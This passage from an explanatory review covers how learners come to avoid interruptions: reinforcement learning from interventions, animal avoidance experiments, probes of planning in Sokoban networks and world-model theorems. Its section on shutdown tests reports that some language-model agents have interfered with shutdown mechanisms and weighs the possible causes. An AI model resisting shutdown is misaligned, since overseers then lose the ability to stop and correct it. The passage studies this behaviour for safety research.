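φ(s, a) + ω·D(π(s) ‖ π₀(s))

where π₀ is the original policy, D measures how far the new policy's action probabilities depart from the original ones, and ω sets how much this departure counts. If several actions avoid interventions, the agent favours those that the original policy was more likely to take. The lander therefore keeps trying to land, but changes how it does so.

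Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective never has a higher intervention rate than the original, and has a lower one if any improvement is possible. RLIF, however, can increase the intervention rate if it favors varied actions too strongly.

They also tested both methods with late, false and missed interventions. The percentages below are success rates in tests without a supervisor.

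| Interventions during training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| immediate | 62% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| false alarm in 90% of runs | 67% | 91% |
| false alarm in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |
| 99% of necessary interventions missed | 20% | 95% |

RLIF's scores often had margins of error of about 20 percentage points, so small differences between them mean little. The effect of a 32-step delay is much larger than these margins. A late intervention penalises whatever the agent is doing at the time, which makes it harder to learn which earlier action caused the problem. RIFT still has the original policy to guide it. False alarms harm RIFT more than missed interventions do, because each one ends the run before the agent can learn what would have come next.

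RIFT agents can also learn behavior beyond that of the policy they started from. In one test, the supervisor intervened even at descent speeds that the expert normally used. The agents learned to approach the ground more slowly than either the expert or the original policy, and sometimes circled back to try again if the first landing failed.

RIFT depends on the original policy containing information that the interventions do not provide. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by training an original policy on the intervention penalties alone. That policy succeeded nearly half the time, but RIFT barely improved it. They also prove that no rule for choosing among intervention-free behaviours can be best for every possible task.

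All of these experiments used simulated supervisors based on policies trained for the task. Pronovost and colleagues leave tests with people for later work, so the results do not show how well RIFT would work with a person who gets tired or changes their mind about when to intervene.

The networks also learned to avoid interventions, even with no penalty, when the training data marked each intervention as the end of a run, as the theory of interruptions predicts.

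### Shutdown tests of language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A language-model agent can also run commands and use other software to carry out a task. Developers often train these models further with reinforcement learning, so in principle an agent could learn to avoid shutdowns the way a robot learns to avoid takeovers. If interruptions repeatedly cut off reward during training, the model might become more likely to take actions that keep it running.

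Shutdown evaluations measure how often an agent lets someone stop it before it finishes its task. Researchers can vary the instructions, the reason for the shutdown or the amount of work left, and compare the results. In some tests, language-model agents have interfered with a shutdown mechanism.

Such a result does not show why the agent acted as it did. The agent may have learned the response in earlier training, or it may have worked out from its instructions that it couldn't finish the task if it was switched off. It could work this out even if nobody had ever interrupted it during training. It may also have misunderstood conflicting instructions, or followed a pattern from stories in which machines resist being switched off. More than one of these causes could contribute to the same action.

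Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and this text can provide some evidence of how they chose the action. If an agent writes that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing and then blocks the shutdown, it may have reasoned its way to that choice. But the text may omit the actual cause of the action, or justify a response that the model had already learned. An agent that writes nothing about the shutdown may still have reasoned about it, because the network could do the relevant computation without putting it into words.

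A revaluation test could help. Researchers might tell the agent that another program will complete the task after the shutdown, so stopping would no longer leave the task unfinished. If the agent then allows the shutdown, it has used the new information, but it may have done so through a learned rule for statements of this kind, much as a Q-learner can store separate responses for a lamp that is on or off. If it still resists, its response may be fixed, or it may have doubted or overlooked the statement.

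To find out whether training causes avoidance, researchers would have to vary the training. They could train two copies of the same model on tasks with interruptions, but let the interruptions reduce only one copy's reward, and then test both with an unfamiliar kind of shutdown. If the copy that had lost reward resisted more often, that would be evidence of learned avoidance. However, training might have taught that copy to reason about how to stay running instead of giving it a stored response, and researchers could not tell which from how often each copy resisted.

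## Experiments on avoidance learning in animals and people

Psychologists had trouble telling a stored response from a reasoned one long before language models existed. An animal that acts before a shock arrives seems to foresee it, and experiments on this behaviour go back more than a hundred years.

### From escape to avoidance

*On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* (Oleson and Cheer, 2013) describes an early experiment by the American psychologist John B. Watson. He placed electrodes under a person's palm and finger and rang a bell two seconds before a mild shock. Lifting the finger broke the circuit. At first people lifted it when they felt the shock, but within a few trials they lifted it at the bell and received no shock.

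Experiments with animals often use a box with a low barrier across the middle. A light or buzzer comes on, and some seconds later the animal receives a shock through the floor unless it has jumped to the other side. In early trials it jumps once the shock has begun, and later it jumps at the signal. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) calls the early response escape, because it gets the animal away from a shock that has already begun, and the later one avoidance, because it prevents the shock. An animal can also avoid a shock by staying where it is. Rats prefer the dark, but a rat that receives a shock on entering a dark compartment will often stay in the bright one next time.

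Animals may also stop the shock in ways the experimenter did not intend. Oleson and Cheer trained rats to press a lever, but early in training some balanced their hind paws on a single bar of the electrified floor and propped their front paws against the wall, so no current could flow. This behaviour faded as the rats learned to use the lever.

### How can a missing shock teach anything?

A rat that presses the lever in time receives no shock. But it also receives no shock at many other moments, so it is hard to see how the absence of one could make the rat more likely to press again. Most psychologists of the early twentieth century wanted to explain behaviour by events that had occurred, which ruled out explaining the lever press by a shock that never came.

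Some researchers treated avoidance as a reflex, similar to the way Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that came before food. Vladimir Bekhterev's dogs, for example, learned to flex a leg at a signal for shock. But Pavlov's dogs got their food whether or not they salivated, while in an avoidance experiment the response prevents the shock, so the consequences of the response seemed to matter.

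Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory of 1947 combined Pavlovian and instrumental learning. First, the animal comes to fear a signal because a shock follows it. Then any response that ends the signal, or takes the animal away from it, reduces the fear, and this relief makes the response more likely next time. Because the relief immediately follows the response, the theory does not require the absence of a shock to reinforce it. In Mowrer's view, the animal is escaping from the signal, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

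If fear drives avoidance, as the theory holds, avoidance should weaken as fear fades, but researchers who measured the two separately found that it did not. Richard Solomon and colleagues trained dogs to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer to avoid a shock. Playing the buzzer repeatedly without a shock normally reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had permanently turned off the shock device. Leon Kamin and colleagues measured fear in rats by how much a warning signal interrupted their pressing a lever for food. The signal interrupted rats with 27 trials of avoidance training less than it did rats with fewer trials.

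Murray Sidman's rats learned to avoid shocks that came at fixed intervals without any light or sound beforehand, which was another difficulty for the theory because there was no obvious signal to escape from. Defenders of the theory replied that the passage of time, or the feel of the animal's own movements, could serve as a signal. Other animals learned to avoid a shock even though the warning signal stayed on after they had responded.

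Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed in 1973 that an animal learns to expect a shock if it does not respond and no shock if it does, and that it prefers no shock. Under this expectancy theory, avoidance can outlast fear. A dog that always jumps when the buzzer sounds never finds out what would happen if it stayed, so it continues to expect a shock. If someone blocks the jump while the buzzer sounds, the dog can learn that the shocks have stopped. This procedure, called response prevention, reduces avoidance.

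Seligman and Johnston did not say how fear and expectation are related, so their theory could not explain why fear returns when someone prevents the response. Peter Lovibond's later version derives fear from the expectation itself. When the animal cannot respond, it expects a shock again and so becomes afraid. Lovibond also assumes that all such learning consists of explicit knowledge, which Krypotos and colleagues regard as debatable for nonhuman animals.

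Expectancy theory assumes that the animal has a small model of the world, with an outcome for each action, whereas two-factor theory assumes only that a signal has become unpleasant and that relief has strengthened a response.

### Fear as a negative value

Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, describe an actor-critic version of the two-factor theory. The critic learns negative values for the signal and the moments after it, which corresponds to learning fear. The actor then learns the avoidance response, because the critic's error is positive when an expected shock does not arrive. Michael Moutoussis and colleagues developed such an account in *A Temporal Difference Account of Avoidance Learning* (2008), and Maia's 2010 actor-critic model also drew on Mowrer.

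In *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018) describe the barrier experiment as eleven states. A light comes on in State 1. If the animal stays where it is, it passes through States 2 to 5 as time elapses and reaches State 6, where it receives a shock about ten seconds after the light comes on. If it jumps the barrier, it incurs a small penalty but moves to the safe States 7 to 11.

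Suppose that the shock counts as −10, a jump costs 1, the safe side has a value of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. An animal that has never been able to jump learns these values:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds after the light | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Value | −6.56 | −7.29 | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |

If the animal now jumps in State 1, the error is −1 − (−6.56) = +5.56. Safety has a value of only 0, but reaching it is much better than the critic predicted, which is why Lloyd and Dayan distinguish between "better" and "good."

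The same arithmetic explains how avoidance can outlast fear. Once the animal jumps every time, the value of State 1 rises from −6.56 to −1, while the actor keeps its strong preference for jumping. The animal needs the negative value to learn the response, but not to keep making it. If an experimenter first played the signal alone until all the values had returned to 0, as Solomon's group tried to do with their dogs, each jump would produce an error of −1. The preference would then weaken gradually instead of disappearing with the fear, and a smaller penalty for jumping would make it weaken more slowly.

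A learner of this kind can also avoid shocks that come without a warning signal, as long as its input includes the time since the last shock or response. The moments just before a shock then become states with negative values.

### Safety signals

In many experiments, a sound or light follows the avoidance response and marks a period without shocks. Jerzy Konorski suggested that this safety signal strengthens the response by inhibiting fear.

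In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014) tested whether a safety signal could reinforce avoidance in seven rats. No signal warned the rats of the shocks, and each effective lever press gave them five seconds of safety. The rats then had a choice of two levers that avoided shocks equally well, but only one also produced a five-second sound. They pressed that lever more often. When the experimenters moved the sound to the other lever, the rats' preference followed it, and the preference persisted in a session without shocks.

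An actor-critic learner could behave the same way. Without the sound, it can't distinguish the safe five seconds from the rest of the session, so it gives both the same negative value and a press appears to change nothing. The sound lets it recognize the safe period and give it a higher value, which makes the prediction error after a press positive.

Safety signals can also affect how long avoidance lasts. Radell, Beck and colleagues (2015), in *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning*, extended the actor-critic model of the simulated rats that learned to press a lever during a warning tone. They wanted to explain an experiment in which some rats saw a flashing light during safe periods in training. When the experimenters then switched off the shocks and left out the light, female rats trained with the light stopped avoiding sooner than females trained without it, but males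 showed no such difference.

The model reproduced this pattern when, for females, a shock counted as −8 instead of −4 and the critic's learning rate was 0.01 instead of 0.05. Radell and colleagues based both changes on other findings, such as females' greater sensitivity to shock. The simulations suggested that the light had been reinforcing the response, so removing it took away part of the reinforcement. Fitting known results is weaker evidence for a model than predicting new ones. The model also predicts that the effect depends on how long the safe period and the light last, which an experiment could test.

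### When the shock is switched off

Moutoussis and colleagues reproduce data from an experiment that separated learning to avoid a shock from preventing one. At first the rodents could not leave their compartment, and they received a shock about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then gave them access to the other side and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner, even though there were no longer any shocks to prevent.

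The values the animals had already learned would be enough to explain this, because leaving State 1 produces a positive error whether or not the shock device is still on. The result shows that avoidance can develop even when the response has never affected whether the animal was shocked. It does not decide between the two theories, because an animal that expected a shock would also learn to jump.

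The animals then kept avoiding for many trials without a shock. Eventually they waited longer, and after 270 trials they stayed in the first compartment past the time when the shock used to come.

Like the agent in the three-state numerical example, the trained animal has settled on leaving early. State 2 keeps its value of −7.29 because the animal no longer goes there. If it does hesitate, an error of −5.56 makes it less likely to hesitate again.

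But the animal sometimes hesitates. If it then jumps from State 2, it loses 1 instead of the predicted 7.29. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of State 2 rises to −6.66. It takes 39 such late jumps before waiting in State 1 looks no worse than jumping at once. If the animal is late on one trial in ten, this takes about 390 trials, and then the later states have to lose their negative values too. An animal that avoids more reliably would take longer, because it makes fewer of the mistakes it could learn from.

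A simulation of response prevention removed the option to jump. The learner then had to pass through all six states without a shock, and the negative values shrank. They only had to become small enough for the learner to stay in the first compartment some of the time. After that, it could learn the rest from ordinary experience.

A value learner should therefore avoid later and later and finally stop, as the rodents did. Moutoussis and colleagues point out that this does not seem to happen in anxiety disorders. People with these disorders can go on avoiding harmless situations, and their fear may even grow while nothing bad happens.

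Giving the learner explicit beliefs does not solve this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that coffee shops are harmless, and that otherwise half of all visits end in ridicule. After one visit without ridicule, the probability that coffee shops are harmless should be

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18

If a person thinks a place might be harmless, and that a harmful place would cause trouble at least sometimes, an uneventful visit can only make them more confident that the place is harmless. Avoidance slows this learning by reducing the number of such visits, but it can't make the fear stronger.

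Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that anxious people may treat an uneventful visit as a near disaster. Someone who felt afraid in the coffee shop might conclude that something terrible had almost happened and ignore the harmless explanation. Gamblers make the opposite mistake when they take a near miss as a sign that they are about to win. Moutoussis and colleagues propose experiments to test this hypothesis about anxiety. The ordinary value update doesn't account for near misses because it uses only the reward the learner received.

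### Does a rat press for the sound?

Slow extinction is consistent with both a stored response and an expectation that the animal never tests. Fernando and colleagues therefore ran a revaluation test on their rats' safety signal, a sound, to find out whether a rat presses the lever because it expects the sound or because the sound has strengthened a habit of pressing.

The researchers used morphine to change the value of the sound. Over four days, rats in the paired group had two sessions in which they received morphine and heard the sound 15 times, and two in which they received saline and heard nothing. The unpaired group received morphine before the silent sessions and saline before the sessions with the sound, so both groups received the same amount of morphine and heard the sound equally often. None of these sessions included a lever or a shock.

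In a later test without drugs or shocks, each effective press again produced the sound. Among the 17 rats, the paired group pressed more often than the unpaired group, so morphine had made the sound more valuable. A separate experiment with 16 rats and the stimulant d-amphetamine found no such effect.

This result did not show whether the rats pressed in order to hear the sound, because they heard it during the test and could learn from it. To test this, Fernando and colleagues used another 14 rats, although their statistics correspond to an analysis of 11. In the first 10 minutes of the 30-minute test, pressing the lever produced no sound, and the two groups pressed at similar rates. Once pressing produced the sound again, the paired group pressed more than the unpaired group.

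A model-free learner would produce the same pattern. The morphine sessions raise the value of the sound, but the tendency to press doesn't change until a press produces the sound and, with it, a larger prediction error than before. A rat that pressed because it expected the sound should have pressed more from the start. With so few rats, a small difference in the first 10 minutes could have gone undetected. The later increase shows that the morphine treatment had worked.

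However, the lever press was not a pure habit. In a related experiment, Fernando and colleagues gave rats shocks under morphine, again without a lever. These rats later pressed less, even though the test included no shocks they could have learned from. This suggests that they had some representation of the shock that pressing prevents. But the chamber itself may also have become less frightening, which could reduce pressing even if the rats did not know what a press does.

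Fernando and colleagues conclude that the same response may be partly a habit, strengthened by the safety signal, and partly goal-directed, aimed at avoiding the shock. They trained the rats for about a month and suggest that rats with less training might also have responded to the new value of the sound. In experiments with food, long training makes habits more likely.

### People who had to avoid pain

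Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, looked for the same two processes in 15 people, 13 of them men. On each trial, a person made two left-or-right choices, which led to one of four pictures and then to one of four coloured coins. The coins stood for 0, 1, 2 or 4 electric shocks. The experimenters set the shock strength for each person at 5 on a scale from 0 (not painful) to 10 (intolerable).

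In some blocks of trials, the person received the number of shocks shown on the chosen coin. The best coin was always the same, so stored action values could work well. In other blocks, a coloured box appeared at the start of each trial. Only a coin of the same colour kept its number, and any other coin brought 4 shocks. These blocks favoured planning, because the colour of the box changed at random from one trial to the next and gave the coins new values before the person made any choice.

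Wang and colleagues fitted two algorithms to the choices. One was a form of Sarsa, and the other learned how likely each action was to lead to each picture or coin and used these probabilities to plan. A third model combined the two, shifting between them according to how reliable each had recently been, judged by its prediction errors. Sarsa fitted people's choices better when the coins kept their values, and the planning algorithm fitted them better when the box colour mattered.

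This is good evidence that people do not always avoid pain in the same way, but weaker evidence that they plan. A model-free learner could keep separate values for each colour of box, like the corridor robot with separate entries for a lamp that is on or off. Wang and colleagues tried to make this strategy less useful by varying the chance that an action led to its usual place, between 90% and 50%, without announcing the changes. But the Sarsa learner in their comparison could not keep separate values for each colour, so they did not compare planning with the strongest model-free alternative.

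They also compared their results with those of an earlier experiment, in which people made similar choices to earn money. Only one of the combined model's six parameters differed reliably between the two experiments. People revised their estimate of the model-free system's reliability faster when they were avoiding pain, so a run of surprising outcomes would make them switch to planning sooner.

Switching sooner may have been a disadvantage. When the coins kept their values but each action led to either place half the time, people chose the best action at the second step less often than chance. They would have done better to stick with their stored values despite the surprises. Wang and colleagues call the comparison provisional because the people who earned money did the task in a brain scanner in a different laboratory.

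### Dopamine and the error signal

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that some midbrain neurons release in short bursts. These neurons become more active when an animal receives an unexpected reward, much as a temporal-difference error becomes positive, and less active when an expected reward fails to arrive. If the same signal drives avoidance learning, dopamine should rise when an animal reaches safety.

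Oleson and Cheer describe their group's measurements in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of this dopamine. A light warned the rats two seconds before repeated shocks began. The rats could press a lever in time to prevent the shocks, or press it later to end them. Either way, a tone then marked 20 seconds of safety. The group began measuring once the rats were avoiding shocks on about half of the trials.

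Dopamine rose during the safety tone by about the same amount whether the rat had avoided the shock or escaped from it, which fits the positive error in the actor-critic account. During the warning light, dopamine rose when the rat went on to avoid the shock and fell when it did not. On the trials without avoidance, the rat often seemed to freeze at first. In rats that could not escape, a sound that predicted a shock also reduced dopamine.

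The rise in dopamine at the warning light is harder to explain. In the numerical example, the light always has a negative value, even for an animal that avoids every shock, because each jump still carries a penalty of 1. An unexpected light should therefore produce a negative error. Oleson and Cheer propose that the warning signal comes to predict safety after enough training. Lloyd and Dayan suggest that dopamine may carry only the positive part of the error, which reflects the prospect of reaching safety. Another system, possibly involving serotonin, would carry the negative part, so the total error could be negative even when dopamine rises.

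A simple temporal-difference model also predicts that the response to the safety tone will fade as the warning light comes to predict safety. The rats responded to both the tone and the light, but they still failed to avoid the shock about half the time. To test the prediction, researchers would have to follow the same animals from the start of training until they avoided almost every shock.

Other experiments interfered with dopamine directly. Rats with damaged dopamine neurons failed to learn avoidance but could still escape from a shock in progress, and a drug that restores dopamine reversed the deficit. Drugs that block D2 dopamine receptors impair the learning of avoidance responses but leave fear learning intact. This suggests that the drugs impair the actor and not the critic. But the same drugs can make animals freeze more, which could stop them from responding even if they have learned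 the response.

### What carries over to artificial learners

Animals have defensive reactions that a value learner does not have. Rats learn to avoid a shock much faster by running than by rearing up on their hind legs. Robert Bolles argued that a frightened animal chooses from a small set of inborn reactions, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, because an animal that had to learn about predators by trial and error might die in its first encounter with one. These reactions can also interfere with avoidance. Lloyd and Dayan describe squirrel monkeys that pulled at their leash whenever they received a shock and were unable to pull less, although pulling brought on the next shock sooner. A Q-learner with the same penalties would learn to stop pulling, provided it tried the alternatives often enough.

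People can avoid things that have never hurt them, because someone warned them or because they connect those things with others that have. Erik Augustson and Michael Dougher taught people to sort eight stimuli into two arbitrary groups. They then paired one member of one group with a shock, which people could avoid by pressing a button. People also pressed the button for other members of that group, which had never been paired with a shock. A neural network might do the same if it represented the members of the group similarly to one another, but a lookup table could not.

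Earlier experience of control also affects avoidance learning. Dogs that had received inescapable shocks in one place were slow to try escaping in another, where escape was possible. An actor-critic learner that never tries the right action fails in a similar way, but the dogs may have drawn a general conclusion about how much control they had. Lloyd and Dayan note that actor-critic accounts of avoidance have not fully incorporated this factor.

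An animal experiment cannot show how a particular program learned to avoid something, even if the animal and the program behave alike. It can show that certain behaviour is compatible with stored values, and it provides test designs that also work for programs. Such a test may not give a single answer, since the rats' lever pressing changed when the shock was given a new value but not when the sound was.

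Programs are also easier to test in one respect. Fernando and colleagues had to leave out the sound and the shocks to keep their rats from learning during the test, and they had to compare different animals. Researchers can make two identical copies of a neural network, change the value of an outcome for only one, and then keep the weights of both fixed while they observe what each does.

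## Inspection of trained networks: does a policy learned without a model plan?

Besides copying a neural network and freezing its weights, researchers can read every number it computes while it acts, and change some of those numbers to see how its behaviour changes. This lets them examine whether a policy learned without a model plans, which the training method alone does not determine.

"Model-free" describes only how an agent learns. A neural network performs many calculations to turn its input into an action, and training strengthens those that earn more reward. If searching through possible moves earns more, model-free training may produce a network that searches, even though nobody gave it a model or a search procedure. It is also possible that a network trained to copy a planner only stores the planner's answers.

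### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an internal search in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player moves around walls on an 8 × 8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves.

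The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network is recurrent, meaning that it feeds its earlier results back into itself. It makes three passes through all three layers before each move, and each pass is called a tick. Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million steps with a model-free method.

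DRC networks were already known to play Sokoban better than the planning system MuZero, and to solve more puzzles when given extra time before the first move, but a complicated set of learned rules might produce the same results. Bush and colleagues therefore set three conditions for planning: the agent has to form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. None of these requires a separate model of the environment.

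### Reading a plan from the network

To find out whether the network forms plans, Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. For each square, one kind of probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also answer "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so if a probe is accurate, the network's internal numbers contain information about the agent's future behaviour.

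However, a probe might compute the answer itself from the positions of the walls and boxes. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes on the board alone, and these did much worse than the probes that received the network's internal numbers. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for a given square. Including the surrounding squares improved these probes little, but it improved the baseline probes a lot. This suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at the matching position in its memory.

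When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for a whole board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets, though the paths sometimes had a gap.

The paths changed while the network was working. In one puzzle, the network first represented an obvious but infeasible route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. Similar revisions occurred in unfamiliar puzzles where walls appeared or disappeared during play.

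Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 puzzles, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over these ticks, the probes' predictions of the agent's later moves became more accurate although nothing on the board changed, as expected if the network was still improving its plan. The evidence that it evaluates plans is less direct, because it comes mostly from individual examples.

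### Changing the plan

A network could represent its future moves without using this information to choose them. To test whether the agent's plans influence its behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed the plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the shorter option in both sets.

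Each probe has a set of weights for each answer, and adding these weights to the network's numbers for a square pushes the network towards representing that answer. Bush and colleagues added the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of a similar size using probes with random weights.

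| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path | With random weights | Box takes the long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes sometimes diverted the agent too, and their success rates varied widely between sets of random weights. The differences in the third layer are still large and are good evidence that the agent acts on these plans.

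The plans also appeared at about the same time as the benefit from extra computation. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately probes could read a copy's plans, the more additional puzzles it solved when given five steps to "think" before acting.

### How the network abandons a bad route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the search procedure in another DRC network trained on Sokoban. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers per square, which gives 96 channels in total. They found information about paths in 59 of these channels. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell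 by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%.

The weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. To do this, they must encode where each move leads, which is part of a model of the environment. At a wall or other obstacle, the network produces negative numbers. The same weights carry these numbers back along the path until the route disappears and another can take its place.

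Value propagation also works backwards from a penalty, but during training. In the Sokoban network, negative numbers spread back from an obstacle while the network is choosing its moves, with its weights fixed. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to action values. One difference is that the numbers do not get smaller with distance, although every step has a penalty of 0.1. The network still generally prefers shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner.

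Taufeeque and colleagues also found that earlier probes had put weight on channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Their attempts to redirect the agent's own movement succeeded 20.7% of the time using such a probe, compared with 53.2% when they changed the path channels directly. An accurate probe therefore doesn't show which of its inputs affect behaviour.

They found the same main components in four other DRC networks trained from different starting points. Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has a different design, and in a DRC network that played a small version of Pac-Man. These results show that model-free training can produce a planner, but they do not show how often it does. Most of the detailed evidence comes from one architecture and one puzzle, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether planning would emerge in a generic agent and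 environment.

Neither study trained an agent with takeovers, shutdowns or penalties for being stopped. Searching is also more useful in Sokoban than in the corridor. The whole board is visible, and every puzzle has a different layout, so a rule learned in one may fail in the next. The delivery robot meets the same barrier every day, so one stored preference at the junction is enough to avoid it. If a person rather than a barrier stops the robot, a network that searches would also have to predict what that person will do.

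### When an agent's choices reveal a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out an approximate model of its environment from the choices it makes when given those goals, without looking inside the network.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that do not change over time. Every state can be reached from every other, which excludes a permanent shutdown but not a takeover after which the agent resumes its work. The agent always observes the true state, receives a goal as part of its input, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

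A goal can consist of several sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

With δ = 0.1, an agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best agent achieves 80% of the time.

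Suppose a person stops a robot on 20% of its trips into a corridor and then lets it continue. Researchers who don't know this percentage can offer the robot two goals for its next ten trips. One is to be stopped at most r times, and the other is to be stopped more than r times. Each goal requires a different first action, which shows the researchers which goal the robot chose.

A robot that makes the best choice picks the more likely outcome. The probability of at most one stop is 38%, so for r = 1 it picks "more than one". The probability of at most two stops is 68%, so for r = 2 it picks "at most two". The researchers can work out from this switch alone that the probability of a stop on each trip is between about 16% and 26%. More trips would narrow the range. Repeating the procedure for every action and every possible result gives a model of the whole environment.

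An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong number, which makes the estimate less accurate. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.2 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 with goals up to a depth of 11, and at most 0.06 with goals up to a depth of 101. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must maintain that rate for goals up to a depth of 1,001 to have a maximum error of about 0.06.

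The bound is less informative for rare events. If the person stops the robot once in 1,000 trips, the maximum error at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.0047, almost five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard even if its choices reveal little about a rare interruption.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The method's estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

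### Agents that act at random or see only part of the environment

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin between the two goals every time, so its choices would contain no information. The guaranteed accuracy is also somewhat lower for partly random agents.

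The extension also covers agents that cannot observe the true state, even if every state looks the same to them. This is possible because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required trips. It only has to choose the more likely goal at the start, and that choice depends on the probability that the researchers want to recover.

The result depends on defining goals in terms of true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without any information about the probabilities. A penalty for taking longer might also make the result false.

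Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove a related result for partly hidden environments that restart after each run. In their version, the recovered model predicts what the agent will observe. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that an agent must have predictive internal memory if it performs well on average across a family of prediction tasks, even if it does not perform well on every task.

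Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that real agents are unlikely to be equally competent everywhere. They prove that if an agent considers only the current state and its goal, and isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some long enough goal on which it fails more often than that. They therefore test one transition at a time, such as opening a particular door, and guarantee an accurate estimate of its probability only where the agent passes. To run the test, researchers must already have a reliable estimate of the true probability. Where an agent performs poorly, they can construct a false model of the environment in which the same choices would look competent.

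### What one short task leaves out

The theorem does not apply to a robot that has learned only to avoid a barrier, because researchers cannot give it other goals and compare its actions.

The robot's choices don't show how often the barrier blocks the corridor. Turning left at the junction has a value of 0. Going straight on has a value of −8.1 if the barrier is always there and −0.81 if it is there one day in ten, so the robot turns left in both cases. A lookup table would also contain the value of going straight on, but −0.81 could equally come from a barrier that is always there and brings a penalty of 1.

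Richens and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, we cannot use its choices to put useful limits on our estimates of the probabilities in its environment. The delivery robot is not one of these agents, because its stored values include penalties several steps away, but it also lacks the range of goals that the theorem requires.

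### A model that the agent may not use

Even when the theorem applies, it does not show that the agent plans. Suppose an engineer calculates the best answers to the questions about the corridor and stores them in a table, with "more than r" for r = 0 and r = 1, and "at most r" for every higher number. Researchers could recover the same range of 16% to 26% from this table, although the robot only looks up one entry for each question. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

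The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their depth, so a table of answers to all of them would be impractically large. A network that handles many unfamiliar goals is therefore more likely to compute its answers than to look them up. But recovering one probability requires only a small set of goals, and a network could have learned each of those answers separately.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in their Good Regulator theorem (1970) that anything that regulates a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always takes the same action in a given state. Such a regulator could even take a single action in every state, which would be poor evidence that it contains a model.

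### Stored aversion or predicted interruption

Suppose a person in an orange vest sometimes stops a robot in the east corridor. After training, the robot turns into the west corridor whenever it sees the vest. Its network may simply have learned a low value for going east when the vest is in view. Or it may represent the coming interruption and use this to choose a route. Researchers could look for these differences:

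| Test | Stored aversion to the vest | Prediction of the interruption |
|---|---|---|
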